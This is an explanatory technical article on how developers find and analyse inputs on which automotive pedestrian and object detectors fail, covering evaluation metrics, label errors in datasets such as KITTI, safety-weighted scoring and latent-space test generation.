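# Finding the inputs on which automotive perception networks fail: latent analysis, attribution and safety evidence

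## What perception failures are and why they have to be searched for

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, including where other road users are, where the lane runs and which signs apply. Driver-assistance functions such as emergency braking use this description, and automated vehicles plan their paths from it. The network's rules for recognising a pedestrian come from training on labelled images, not from developers writing them down, and they are stored as numerical weights that nobody can read as a specification. A network can therefore perform well on nearly all inputs and still fail on a kind that its developers never considered. Failure detection means finding such inputs, establishing what they have in common, and then removing the cause of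 the failures or guarding against it.

### What the networks output and how developers score it

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so a pedestrian appears as a patch with an outline.

To score a detector, developers compare its boxes with boxes that human annotators drew. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

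IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

If an annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. Most evaluations of pedestrian detectors require an IoU of at least 0.5. Under that rule, the first detection is a true positive, while the second counts as both a false positive (a box without a pedestrian) and a false negative (a pedestrian without a box).

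Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of annotated pedestrians that the detector finds, TP/(TP + FN), and the miss rate is one minus recall. Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 labelled pedestrians, finds 9,400 of them and draws 1,000 boxes where there is no pedestrian. Its recall is 94% and its precision is 9,400/10,400, or about 90%. Both figures depend on who the annotators decided was a pedestrian. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that Caltech, an early and widely used dataset, includes a person walking in an enclosed corridor above the street.

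Both figures also depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which developers discard a box. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors at different thresholds on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of pedestrians with no threshold, 5.6% at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8% at 0.75. For YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, the miss rate rose from 5.9% with no threshold to 62.0% at 0.75.

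Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. The evaluator moves the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes, and *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) calls it the most common metric in the field. It is convenient for ranking detectors, but it averages over many thresholds, and a car typically runs at one chosen threshold.

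For segmentation, evaluators compute IoU for each class from pixel counts, as TP/(TP + FP + FN), so large objects dominate the score. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall covers about a hundredth of the area of one 500 pixels tall, so missing dozens of distant pedestrians could lower the score no more than missing one nearby.

### How an average hides a weak condition

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the invented test set stand in front of a low sun.

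| Condition | Labelled | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 8,600 | 400 | 95.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 | 600 | 94.0% |

Overall recall is a weighted mean, s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₂, where s is the share of pedestrians in the weak condition, r₁ is the recall there and r₂ is the recall elsewhere. The smaller s is, the less r₁ affects overall recall. If pedestrians in low sun made up 1% of the test set, the detector could miss all of them, find 95% of the rest, and still have an overall recall of 94%.

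Real detectors show gaps of this kind. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that, at a threshold of 0.25, they missed pedestrians with a hidden hip, knee or ankle more often than pedestrians with that joint in view, by 21.1 percentage points on average. The gap was 12.2 points for hidden joints of the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed people in side view more often than people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). That gap is smaller but arguably worse, since people in side view are often crossing the road. The gaps kept their direction when the comparison left out pedestrians under 110 pixels tall, so small size alone does not explain them. For Cascade R-CNN, whose recall at this threshold is close to that of the invented detector, the gap for lower-body joints was only about 6 points. This suggests that high average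 recall tends to come with smaller gaps but does not remove them.

Splitting the test set by condition helps only if someone has thought of the condition and the set contains enough examples of it. With 1,000 pedestrians, a measured recall of 80% has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. With 20 pedestrians, the error would be nearly 18 points. Both figures assume that people in the same recording are independent, which they are not.

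Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ran into this limit. He took 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings, and compared ways of choosing 200 of them for close inspection. One was a random draw, and another ranked the frames by risk, with high weights for pedestrians near vehicles and for small or distant ones. Only two of the 1,000 frames counted as night or low light. The random draw contained neither and the risk ranking picked out both, but two frames are next to no evidence about driving at night. Of the 200 top-ranked frames, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risk-relevant condition, against 34.0% in the random draw. That contrast overstates the gain, because 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to no risk condition by the study's own definition and could not count, which limits a random draw to about 37% on average. The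 very small detector in the test also missed over 95% of the pedestrians in the random draw.

### From a weakness in the network to a hazard on the road

None of these misses requires a broken part. The standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a severed camera cable, a flipped memory bit or a programming error. In the low-sun example, the camera, chip and software all work as designed and the network computes what its weights prescribe, but the output still lacks a pedestrian. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", for such cases. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour once some condition activates it.

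Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, written at the supplier Bosch, place one more link in front of ISO's chain of cause and effect. They call it a safety concern, meaning the source of a functional insufficiency in a neural network. The invented detector can illustrate the whole chain:

- **Safety concern:** the training recordings contain very few pedestrians in front of a low sun.
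- **Functional insufficiency:** the trained network responds only weakly to dark silhouettes without visible clothing or faces. On an overcast day this has no effect.
- **Triggering condition:** one evening the car turns into a street leading west, and a man steps off the kerb with the sun behind him.
- **Wrong output** (ISO's term is output insufficiency): the network produces no box for him.
- **Hazardous behaviour:** the planning software receives an empty road, and the car does not brake.

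A wrong output does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. A radar may detect the man independently, in which case the camera network's weakness is dangerous only in combination with a weakness in the radar. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also orders a stop, the output is wrong but the car behaves correctly. The invented detector's 600 misses are therefore 600 wrong outputs but a smaller, unknown number of hazards. ISO calls a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

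The distinction between functional insufficiencies and faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, and Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to the limitations of neural networks. They also note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although the introduction to ISO 21448 mentions machine learning. In practice, the two differ in their remedies. The low-sun weakness requires different training data, another sensor, or a restriction on when the system may drive, and can't be repaired by replacing a component or correcting a line of code.

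Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns in four categories.

1. The open world: no one can fully specify the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work), no dataset covers it, and it changes over time.
2. Data: leakage between training and test sets, poor labels, biases, and a mismatch between development data and the data on the road, for instance after a change of camera.
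3. The network itself: side effects of design choices in training, unreliable confidence scores, brittleness (a small change in the input causes a large change in the output), and incomprehensibility.
4. Evaluation: a mismatch between what developers intend, specify and obtain, metrics that ignore safety, and unknown behaviour in rare cases. Average recall, for example, gives a pedestrian 100 metres away the same weight as one at the bumper.

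Two of their observations explain why developers have to search for failures and then for causes. The first is that different concerns can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies. The network might miss the man at the kerb because of the sun, because annotators labelled backlit people carelessly, or because the new camera renders contrast differently. If the labels are the cause, more low-sun recordings labelled just as carelessly would not help. The second observation is that two networks with equal scores can have entirely different weaknesses. It seems to follow that a list of one version's weaknesses does not simply carry over to the next, and that the search has to start again after retraining.

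### Evidence from inside the network

A list of missed pedestrians does not reveal why the network missed them. Two kinds of internal evidence narrow the question down.

A network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The list for an image, or for one region of it, is called an embedding. Each embedding is a point in the latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the list, often hundreds or thousands. Inputs that the network processes similarly lie close together in this space. If many of the 200 low-sun misses form a tight cluster, they may share a cause, and a developer can find the cluster before anyone has thought of low sun as a category. But closeness depends on the network's own features, so a cluster may not match anything a person would name.

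An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each pixel or internal unit contributed to one of a network's outputs. When the network correctly detects a pedestrian, the high scores would ideally be on the pedestrian's body. High scores on the zebra crossing underneath would suggest that the network has partly learned to associate pedestrians with crossings and may miss people who cross elsewhere.

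### Corner cases and the two places to look for them

Researchers often call these situations corner cases. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) sorts them into five levels, from the theoretically easiest to detect to the hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image signal, in large parts or in one spot | The setting sun blinds the camera; a leaf sticks to the windscreen |
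| Domain | The general setting | Piles of snow along the road; traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street; a pedestrian on crutches |
| Scene | A known thing in an odd place or in odd numbers | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

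Low sun is at the lowest level and can be recognised from a single frame, whereas the person behind the trailer becomes a corner case only over several frames.

Breitenstein and colleagues use the term for situations that depart from normal traffic, while other authors use it for any input on which a network errs. The two sets overlap only partly. A network may handle unusual conditions such as snow without trouble. Detectors more often miss pedestrians seen from the side, yet this view is common, accounting for 31% of the pedestrians in the data of Khoshkdahan and colleagues. A search confined to unusual situations would miss weaknesses of this sort.

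Breitenstein and colleagues distinguish two uses for a corner-case detector. Offline, during development, it selects training and test material from large amounts of recorded data. Online, in the vehicle, it monitors for corner cases and warns of them as they happen. Developers working offline can draw on human labels, use hours of computing time and look at the images. In the moving car there are no labels, and a warning is useful only if it comes in time for the car to react.

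Developers first define what counts as a failure, for instance a pedestrian above a certain height whom no predicted box matches at an IoU of 0.5. They collect failing inputs from recordings or generate new ones. They then group the failures by their embeddings, which might reduce 600 misses to a manageable number of sets. They try to explain each set using attribution maps and whatever its images visibly share. To test an explanation, they change only the suspected cause, say by putting a low sun behind a pedestrian whom the network normally detects, and check whether the box disappears. They repair the weakness, often with additional training data, and test again for new ones. For triggering conditions that nobody has found, they add a runtime monitor, which estimates during driving whether the perception network is failing. Finally, they argue in a safety case (a structured argument, backed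 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) that the remaining risk is acceptable.

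## Defining a failure and collecting failing inputs from recordings

Developers need to define what counts as a failure before they can collect failing inputs. This definition determines which images they analyze later, so a careless choice can hide a real weakness or suggest one that does not exist.

### Matching boxes to labels

For each frame, the evaluator pairs the detector's boxes with the annotators' labels. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. A box qualifies for a label if it has the same class and their IoU exceeds 0.5. If several boxes qualify, the one with the largest overlap is the match and counts as a true positive, and the others are false positives. A label with no match is a miss.

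TIDE, a toolkit for analysing detector errors, then sorts the unmatched boxes and labels into six types. It uses a second threshold, treating a box as lying on background if its IoU with every label is below 0.1.

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class confusion | IoU of at least 0.5 with a label of another class | A well-placed "cyclist" box on a pedestrian |
| Badly placed box | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with a label of the right class | A "pedestrian" box around the head and shoulders only |
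| Both at once | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with a label of another class | A "cyclist" box around a pedestrian's legs |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with a label that a higher-scoring box has already matched | Two boxes on one pedestrian |
| False alarm on background | IoU below 0.1 with every label | A "pedestrian" box on a litter bin |
| Complete miss | No match, and no class confusion or badly placed box to account for it | No box for the man in front of the low sun |

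A badly placed box or a wrong class usually leaves a pedestrian unmatched, so it counts as a miss. Its consequences on the road can be very different from those of failing to detect the pedestrian at all. For example, a planner will probably still brake for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) goes further and argues that avoiding a collision requires neither the right class nor a separate box for each person, provided that the boxes cover whatever is there and the risk calculation assumes worst-case motion.

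TIDE's error types describe a detector's output and can mislead about the cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE lists as bad placement mostly come from the part of the detector that assigns classes. For example, a detector might generate several candidate boxes for one person, score the well-placed box too low and keep a poorly placed one. A developer who relied on the error type would then work on box placement without fixing the cause.

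Counts also don't measure how much each error type lowers the overall score. Bolya and colleagues therefore correct one type at a time, starting from the uncorrected output each time, and measure the change in average precision, ΔAP = AP(corrected) − AP. Earlier tools corrected the types one after another, which exaggerated the effect of whichever type came last, because precision rises faster once few false positives remain.

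The IoU and confidence thresholds both change the list of failures. In the earlier example, the box that was 20 pixels off was a miss at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but would be a correct detection at 0.3. At 0.7, a common threshold for cars, even the box that was 10 pixels off would be a miss. Raising the confidence threshold adds misses, and the same value is stricter for some detectors than for others. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) used a threshold of 0.5 for two of its detectors and 0.98 for a third, Faster R-CNN, which made many false detections with high confidence. It makes sense to use the confidence threshold the detector will use in the car, and to store the best raw score beside each miss, because a pedestrian who scores 0.24 when the threshold is 0.25 is a different problem from one who draws no response at all.

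We can now apply this procedure to the invented detector. We calculated its earlier figures as if all 10,000 labels were correct, but the matching leaves 640 labels without a box, and some of those will turn out to be wrong.

### Frames or objects

The entries on a failure list can be frames or objects. Whole frames are simple to judge, since a frame fails if it contains at least one miss. But a detector that misses each pedestrian independently with a probability of 6% fails on 6% of the frames with one pedestrian and 46% of the frames with ten, so developers who collect failing frames would mostly collect crowded scenes. An embedding of the whole frame also mainly reflects the street and the weather, and a missed pedestrian 50 pixels tall hardly affects it.

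Each entry in the invented test set is therefore one labelled pedestrian with the image region around them, which leaves out context. Among the corner-case levels of Breitenstein and colleagues, overexposure and snow are properties of the whole frame. A demonstration is unusual only because of the number of people, so a tight crop of one demonstrator shows an ordinary pedestrian. Storing the frame, place and time with each entry helps preserve this context.

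At ten frames per second, a man who waits at the kerb for three seconds appears in 30 frames. If the detector misses him throughout, the list gains 30 failures from one person, which makes the weather that day look dangerous. A miss in a single frame may do no harm, since tracking software can bridge the gap. Ramanagopal and colleagues describe a case in which the detector finds a car only ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway, when a collision may already have happened. One sensible compromise is to count each person once per recording and note the longest run of frames in which the detector missed them.

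### When the label is wrong

If a person on a poster is labelled as a pedestrian, a detector that correctly ignores the poster is counted as missing someone. If a real pedestrian has no label, a correct detection counts as a false alarm, and a miss goes unrecorded. A misplaced label can make an accurate box count as both a miss and a false alarm.

Missing labels are the most common of these errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving dataset that researchers have used since 2012. Crowd workers marked every person they could see. For each box, at least eleven people then answered whether it showed a real human, and at least eleven answered what the person was doing. Multiplying the two results gave a probability that the box contained a pedestrian. The original annotators had labelled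 896 pedestrians, and how many they had overlooked depended heavily on the definition:

| Minimum height | Whole image, probability ≥ 0.5 | Whole image, ≥ 0.8 | Outside "don't care" regions, ≥ 0.5 | Outside "don't care" regions, ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 683 | 272 | 341 | 121 |
| 25 pixels | 454 | 218 | 228 | 97 |
| 40 pixels | 157 | 83 | 91 | 42 |

KITTI's annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled in areas called "don't care" regions. With the middle settings (25 pixels, outside these regions, and a probability of at least 0.5), 228 pedestrians had no label and another 156 had a badly placed one.

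The group has since rechecked all seven main KITTI classes and three other datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) raised the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI and by 5% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. Much of the KITTI increase comes from small objects. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, they found 961 missing labels and 2,174 misplaced ones, so misplaced labels are more common than missing ones for clearly visible objects in KITTI. Labels that mark no real object seem to be rarer, though not negligible. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that manually correcting 97 KITTI images added 430 boxes, 425 of them for cars, and removed 41 of the 566 original boxes as wrong or ambiguous.

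Correcting the labels can change a detector's score drastically. YOLOv8-L, trained on the original KITTI labels, scored an average precision of 74.7 on those labels and 26.7 on the corrected 2026 labels. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some detections counted as false alarms were correct. This moved it from fourth of six detectors to first on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable. They suspect that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. If so, a detector can learn its annotators' omissions, and a test with labels from the same annotators will not reveal this.

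The simplest automatic way to find missing labels is to rank the detector's false alarms by confidence and have people check them from the top. In the 2026 comparison, this beat three purpose-built methods on all four datasets. At its best threshold on KITTI, 57% of the proposals were real label errors, and they covered 62% of all label errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. This ranking cannot include pedestrians that both the detector and the annotators missed. Reviewers also need well-designed questions. In the 2025 study, the cheapest form of review, which asked only "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced more errors than it removed.

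### Boxes that ignore motion

Some label errors are systematic. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, traced one to the handling of lidar data. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, so it measures different objects at different moments, but all the boxes for that sweep refer to a single moment. The annotators had apparently fitted each box to the laser points without allowing for the object's motion between its measurement and that moment. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres during one sweep.

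The correction method treats an object's boxes over a whole sequence as one path. It searches for the positions, headings, speeds, turn rates and accelerations that minimise the sum of three penalties:

- **Motion:** this penalty grows as the path departs from movement with a constant turn rate and acceleration.
- **Fit to the laser points:** the method first shifts each point to where it would have been at the reference time. The penalty grows with the share of points outside the box and with the points' distance from the nearest side of the box.
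- **Distance:** a very small penalty discourages boxes close to the recording vehicle. The lidar hits the near side of an object, so the box should extend away from the vehicle.

The search starts from the original boxes and leaves their sizes unchanged.

Justo Miro and colleagues applied it to ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a proprietary dataset. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors lay mainly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, as expected if ignored motion caused them, and nearby objects were affected as much as distant ones. After correction, the boxes contained 17.5% more of the shifted laser points in Argoverse 2, 30.5% more in TruckScenes and 28.0% more in the proprietary data. These increases are limited evidence that the corrected boxes are more accurate, because the method searches for boxes that contain many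 such points and nobody measured the true positions. The Argoverse sequences were the ten with the fastest traffic, so typical errors in that dataset are probably smaller.

To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers treated the Argoverse 2 labels as correct and shifted them at random by errors of the size they had found. The average precision of VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over FSD, the detector it had overtaken. Unlike these random shifts, the real errors tend to go in one direction within each dataset, so a network trained on such labels may learn the same offset. Its boxes would then match the labels, and the test would record no failure even though the car ahead is a metre from its predicted box.

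If the label for a 4.5-metre car is 1.5 metres too far forward, the IoU of a perfect box falls to 0.5, and any larger shift makes the box count as a miss. Pedestrians walk only about 14 centimetres during a sweep, and the study's figures exclude anything slower than 3 metres per second. This error should therefore have little effect on a list of missed pedestrians, but it could add many false entries to a list of missed vehicles on a motorway.

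### The cleaned list and its two halves

A reviewer looks at all 640 misses of the hypothetical detector. In 40 cases, the label encloses a poster, a shop mannequin or a parking meter instead of a pedestrian. Removing these labels from the test set leaves 600 misses among 9,960 pedestrians, which lowers the miss rate only slightly, from 6.4% to 6.0%. But if the labels had stayed, the posters might later have formed a group of their own, and developers could have spent weeks teaching the network to detect posters. The reviewer checks only misses, so a poster that both the annotators and the detector mistook for a pedestrian still counts as a success.

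The developers then divide the test set into a discovery half and a held-out half, each with 4,980 pedestrians and 300 misses. They look for patterns in the discovery half and use the held-out half only to check them, because anyone who compares enough conditions will find some that look dangerous by chance. Among 100 irrelevant conditions, about five would pass the usual 5% significance test. A real weakness should show a similar miss rate in both halves. The developers put all frames from one recording in the same half. Otherwise, the man at the kerb could produce the same pattern in both halves by himself. Splitting the test set makes the estimates less precise. With 500 pedestrians in low sun instead of 1,000, the sampling error of an 80% recall grows from about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

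### Weighting failures by danger

Most of the 600 misses would probably not have led to an accident. Ranking them by distance is easiest, but it gives a pedestrian 15 metres behind the car the same weight as one 15 metres ahead. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) also considers the path of travel. Its weight for each object depends on the current distance, the closest distance the car and the object would reach, and the time until then. The weight counts as a reward if the detector finds the object and as a penalty if it does not.

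Time to collision is the time until the two paths meet. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, convert it into a criticality between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

If the time is in seconds, C is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply C by a severity I, also between 0 and 1, to get the weight W = C · I. For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents that uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. If the speed is in km/h, the model gives a 40-year-old an 80% probability of serious injury at 50 km/h and 34% at 30 km/h. To score a whole scene, they count the worst case sixteen times and the next worst four times, so that many harmless detections can't outweigh one dangerous miss.

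A safety score can differ sharply from precision and recall. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a KITTI scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects with no false positives. Precision is 100% and recall is 56%, but the safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist who would probably die in a collision.

These calculations depend on assumptions about what people will do next. Time to collision usually assumes constant speed and direction, so a man standing at the kerb is not on a collision course, and his weight stays low until he steps onto the road. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) criticises this simplification and points to reachability analysis, which considers every position that a road user could reach within a given time. As that time increases, the reachable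 zones soon include nearly everyone on a busy street. *Risk Ranked Recall* limits the period to the car's stopping time, since any two objects could collide given unlimited time. Gamerdinger and colleagues assign full criticality to every pedestrian within four seconds' walk, about 5 to 6 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds, so this rule can't replace the time-based ones for a moving car.

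It is better to group all 300 misses in the discovery half, whatever their weight, and then use the weights to decide which group to deal with first. If a filter kept only the most dangerous miss in every twenty, 15 would remain, too few to form groups. The discarded misses could also reveal the cause. If the network responds weakly to dark silhouettes, it may miss them at 60 metres as well as at 15, and most of the examples will be far away. The same weakness can also produce both dangerous and harmless misses, because danger depends on the car's speed and the moment of recording.

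### Recordings without labels

Vehicle fleets record far more than anyone can label, so developers also look for signs of failure that require no labels. The usual approach is to compare two outputs that ought to agree. (Developers can also train a network to predict failures directly, mainly for use in the moving car.)

Detectors often find a car in one frame and lose it in the next, although the image has hardly changed. Ramanagopal and colleagues carry each box forward with a tracker, which can follow a patch of the image without recognising what it shows. If no current detection matches a tracked box with an IoU of at least 0.5, they flag the box as a possible miss. For stereo cameras, they calculate how far each point shifts sideways between the two images, use these shifts to move the right camera's boxes into the left image, and flag any box without a match there.

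Some candidates are wrong because the tracker has drifted, the car is hidden from one camera, or the original box was a false alarm. A classifier therefore sorts them using features such as position, size, confidence and overlap with neighbouring boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues considered only cars. They trained the classifier on 12 sequences from a video game and tested it on 92 others and on KITTI. With RRC, the most accurate of their three detectors, the classifier raised average precision on KITTI from 0.87 to 0.94 for vanished objects and from 0.81 to 0.88 for stereo disagreement.

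These scores measure only how well the method separates true candidates from false ones, so they don't count misses that never became candidates. On KITTI, the tracker yielded 1,335 predicted misses and the stereo comparison 1,509, with only 493 in common. Each cue finds many misses that the other doesn't, which suggests that there are many more that neither finds. As Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge, if the detector never finds a car in any frame or from either camera, there is no disagreement to detect. This is a serious gap for systematic weaknesses. For example, a dark silhouette in front of a low sun looks much the same a tenth of a second later and from a camera slightly to the side, so the detector may miss it every time. The method probably favours objects near the detection threshold, which the detector finds in some frames and loses in others.

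The three detectors date from 2015 to 2017. Current ones are more accurate, but this gap does not depend on accuracy. The method is still useful for deciding where to label. On a map of Oxford, some intersections had about twice as many predicted misses per frame as others that looked similar.

A different kind of sensor shares fewer weaknesses with the camera. A lidar supplies its own light, so in low sun, a person-sized cluster of laser points at the kerb with no matching box in the camera output would be good evidence of a miss. But dense fog impairs both sensors, and neither can detect a child behind a parked van. Lidar points alone also may not distinguish a person from a post.

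*Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024) compared two complete driving systems on a research vehicle in Munich. A modular system, with separate software for perception, prediction and planning, drove the car. An end-to-end network, which goes from sensor data to a driving decision in one step, ran alongside it and produced a path and one of four hazard classes, from "OK" to "Brake". The comparison raised a flag when the two paths diverged, or when the hazard class became more serious but the modular system did not slow down.

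Comparing the paths revealed no real failure. When the car correctly passed a parked vehicle, the network's path stayed in the middle of the lane because the simulated driver it learned from never steered around obstacles. Comparing hazard and speed worked better. In one test, the modular system failed to react properly when a partly hidden pedestrian stepped onto the road, and the safety driver braked. The network had switched to a more serious hazard class. Kaljavesi and colleagues also saw false alarms and missed failures but did not count them, so the method's reliability is unknown. A flag also does not show whether perception was at fault. In the pedestrian test, they could not attribute the fault to a single module.

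They point out that the comparison misses an error when both systems make the same wrong decision. Their set-up makes this more likely because both systems received the same camera images and lidar data. For training on real recordings, the network also used object boxes from the modular system's perception software, so it may have learned to miss some of the same objects. If both systems overlook a pedestrian, nothing in an unlabelled recording reveals the error. To find such a case, developers need a human label, a sensor with different weaknesses, or a generated image in which they already know the pedestrian's position.

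## Generating new inputs on which the network fails

A recording contains only what happened in front of the camera. The invented test set has 1,000 pedestrians in front of a low sun. If one in ten of them is also half hidden by a parked car, and one in ten of those is pushing a pram, only ten remain, which is too few to measure recall.

A detector may fail only at a particular combination of position, size, orientation, colour and background, and real images are unlikely to cover every combination that matters. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) therefore used synthetic images in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. According to Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the specification ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires developers to generate synthetic edge cases.

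### Where the images come from

A driving simulator stores the position of every object and renders the camera's view from that, so the labels are exact and nobody has to make them by hand. It also lets researchers change part of a scene while keeping the rest the same. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software in the simulator CARLA, pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place and with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of the alteration.

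The drawback is that someone has to model every object, and rendered images still differ from camera images. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, warned that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Some methods produce no images. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) generates failure cases from traffic states at a four-way intersection, which tests a vehicle's driving but not its perception.

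Developers can also alter a photograph, for example by adding fog or replacing the background, and keep the rest of the image and its label. Or they can use a generative model, which learns from many images how to turn random numbers into new, similar ones. A generative model requires no 3D modelling, but its results are hard to control. When Boreiko and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, the angle varied from image to image, and in one case the model mixed up the colours of the car and the background.

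### Tiny pixel changes and new scenes

A network's loss measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each input value to make the output worse. Changing a photograph's pixels this way can make a detector miss a pedestrian, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person.

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robustness tests, which check whether the output holds after tiny pixel changes, from generalisation tests, which use new, realistic inputs to check whether the network copes with situations that its training data did not contain. A pixel pattern computed from one network's weights is very unlikely to arise from rain or dirt on the lens, so it mainly concerns security. A new scene on which the network fails might contain a triggering condition that a car could meet on the road.

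### Searching a generator's latent space

The same gradient can steer a generative model. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, did this for networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each training image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number. Training pulls these towards a standard normal distribution, so that a random point near the centre usually decodes into a plausible image. "Conditional" means that the decoder also receives the class, such as "stop sign", so the numbers can describe what varies within a class, such as brightness and size. The possible lists form the generator's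 latent space, which is separate from that of the network under test.

The method has three steps:

1. Train the generator. For GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, Speth and colleagues used about 39,000 images from 43 classes and a latent space with 16 dimensions.
2. Choose a class and a random point z, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. Decode the point, show the image to the classifier, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 16 coordinates. Then shift the point by δ, which starts at zero and is updated 20 times:

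   δ ← clip(δ + 0.05 · sign(∇L), −0.5, 0.5)

Each update moves every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction that increases the loss, and clipping keeps each coordinate within 0.5 of its starting value. The next step is to keep the images for which the classifier gives the right class a low probability, and to cluster their latent points. A dense cluster suggests that the failures share a characteristic.

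The search took about 5 milliseconds per image. The table compares it with decoding random points and not moving them.

| Classifier | Failures, random points | Failures, with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), conventional network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 times |
| Digits (MNIST), SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 times |
| Traffic signs, conventional network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 times |
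| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 times |

The headline gain of 75 times comes from handwritten digits, where random sampling found almost no failures. For traffic signs, the gain was 10 to 25 times. Results varied widely between signs: the conventional network failed on 99.9% of the images generated for "bicycles crossing" but on only 2.6% for "no entry". Results tended to be worse for signs with few training images, and were good for "no entry" and "stop", which have distinctive colours and shapes.

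To test whether the clusters can reveal a cause of failure, Speth and colleagues deliberately gave wrong labels to training images with bright borders and retrained the sign classifier. They then measured how far its failure clusters lay from the average latent position of images with bright borders, using the largest difference in any one coordinate as the distance. For "no passing" signs, with 10% of the training images mislabelled, one cluster of 385 images lay at a distance of 0.41, and its central image had a bright border. In the original classifier, no cluster was closer than 1.09.

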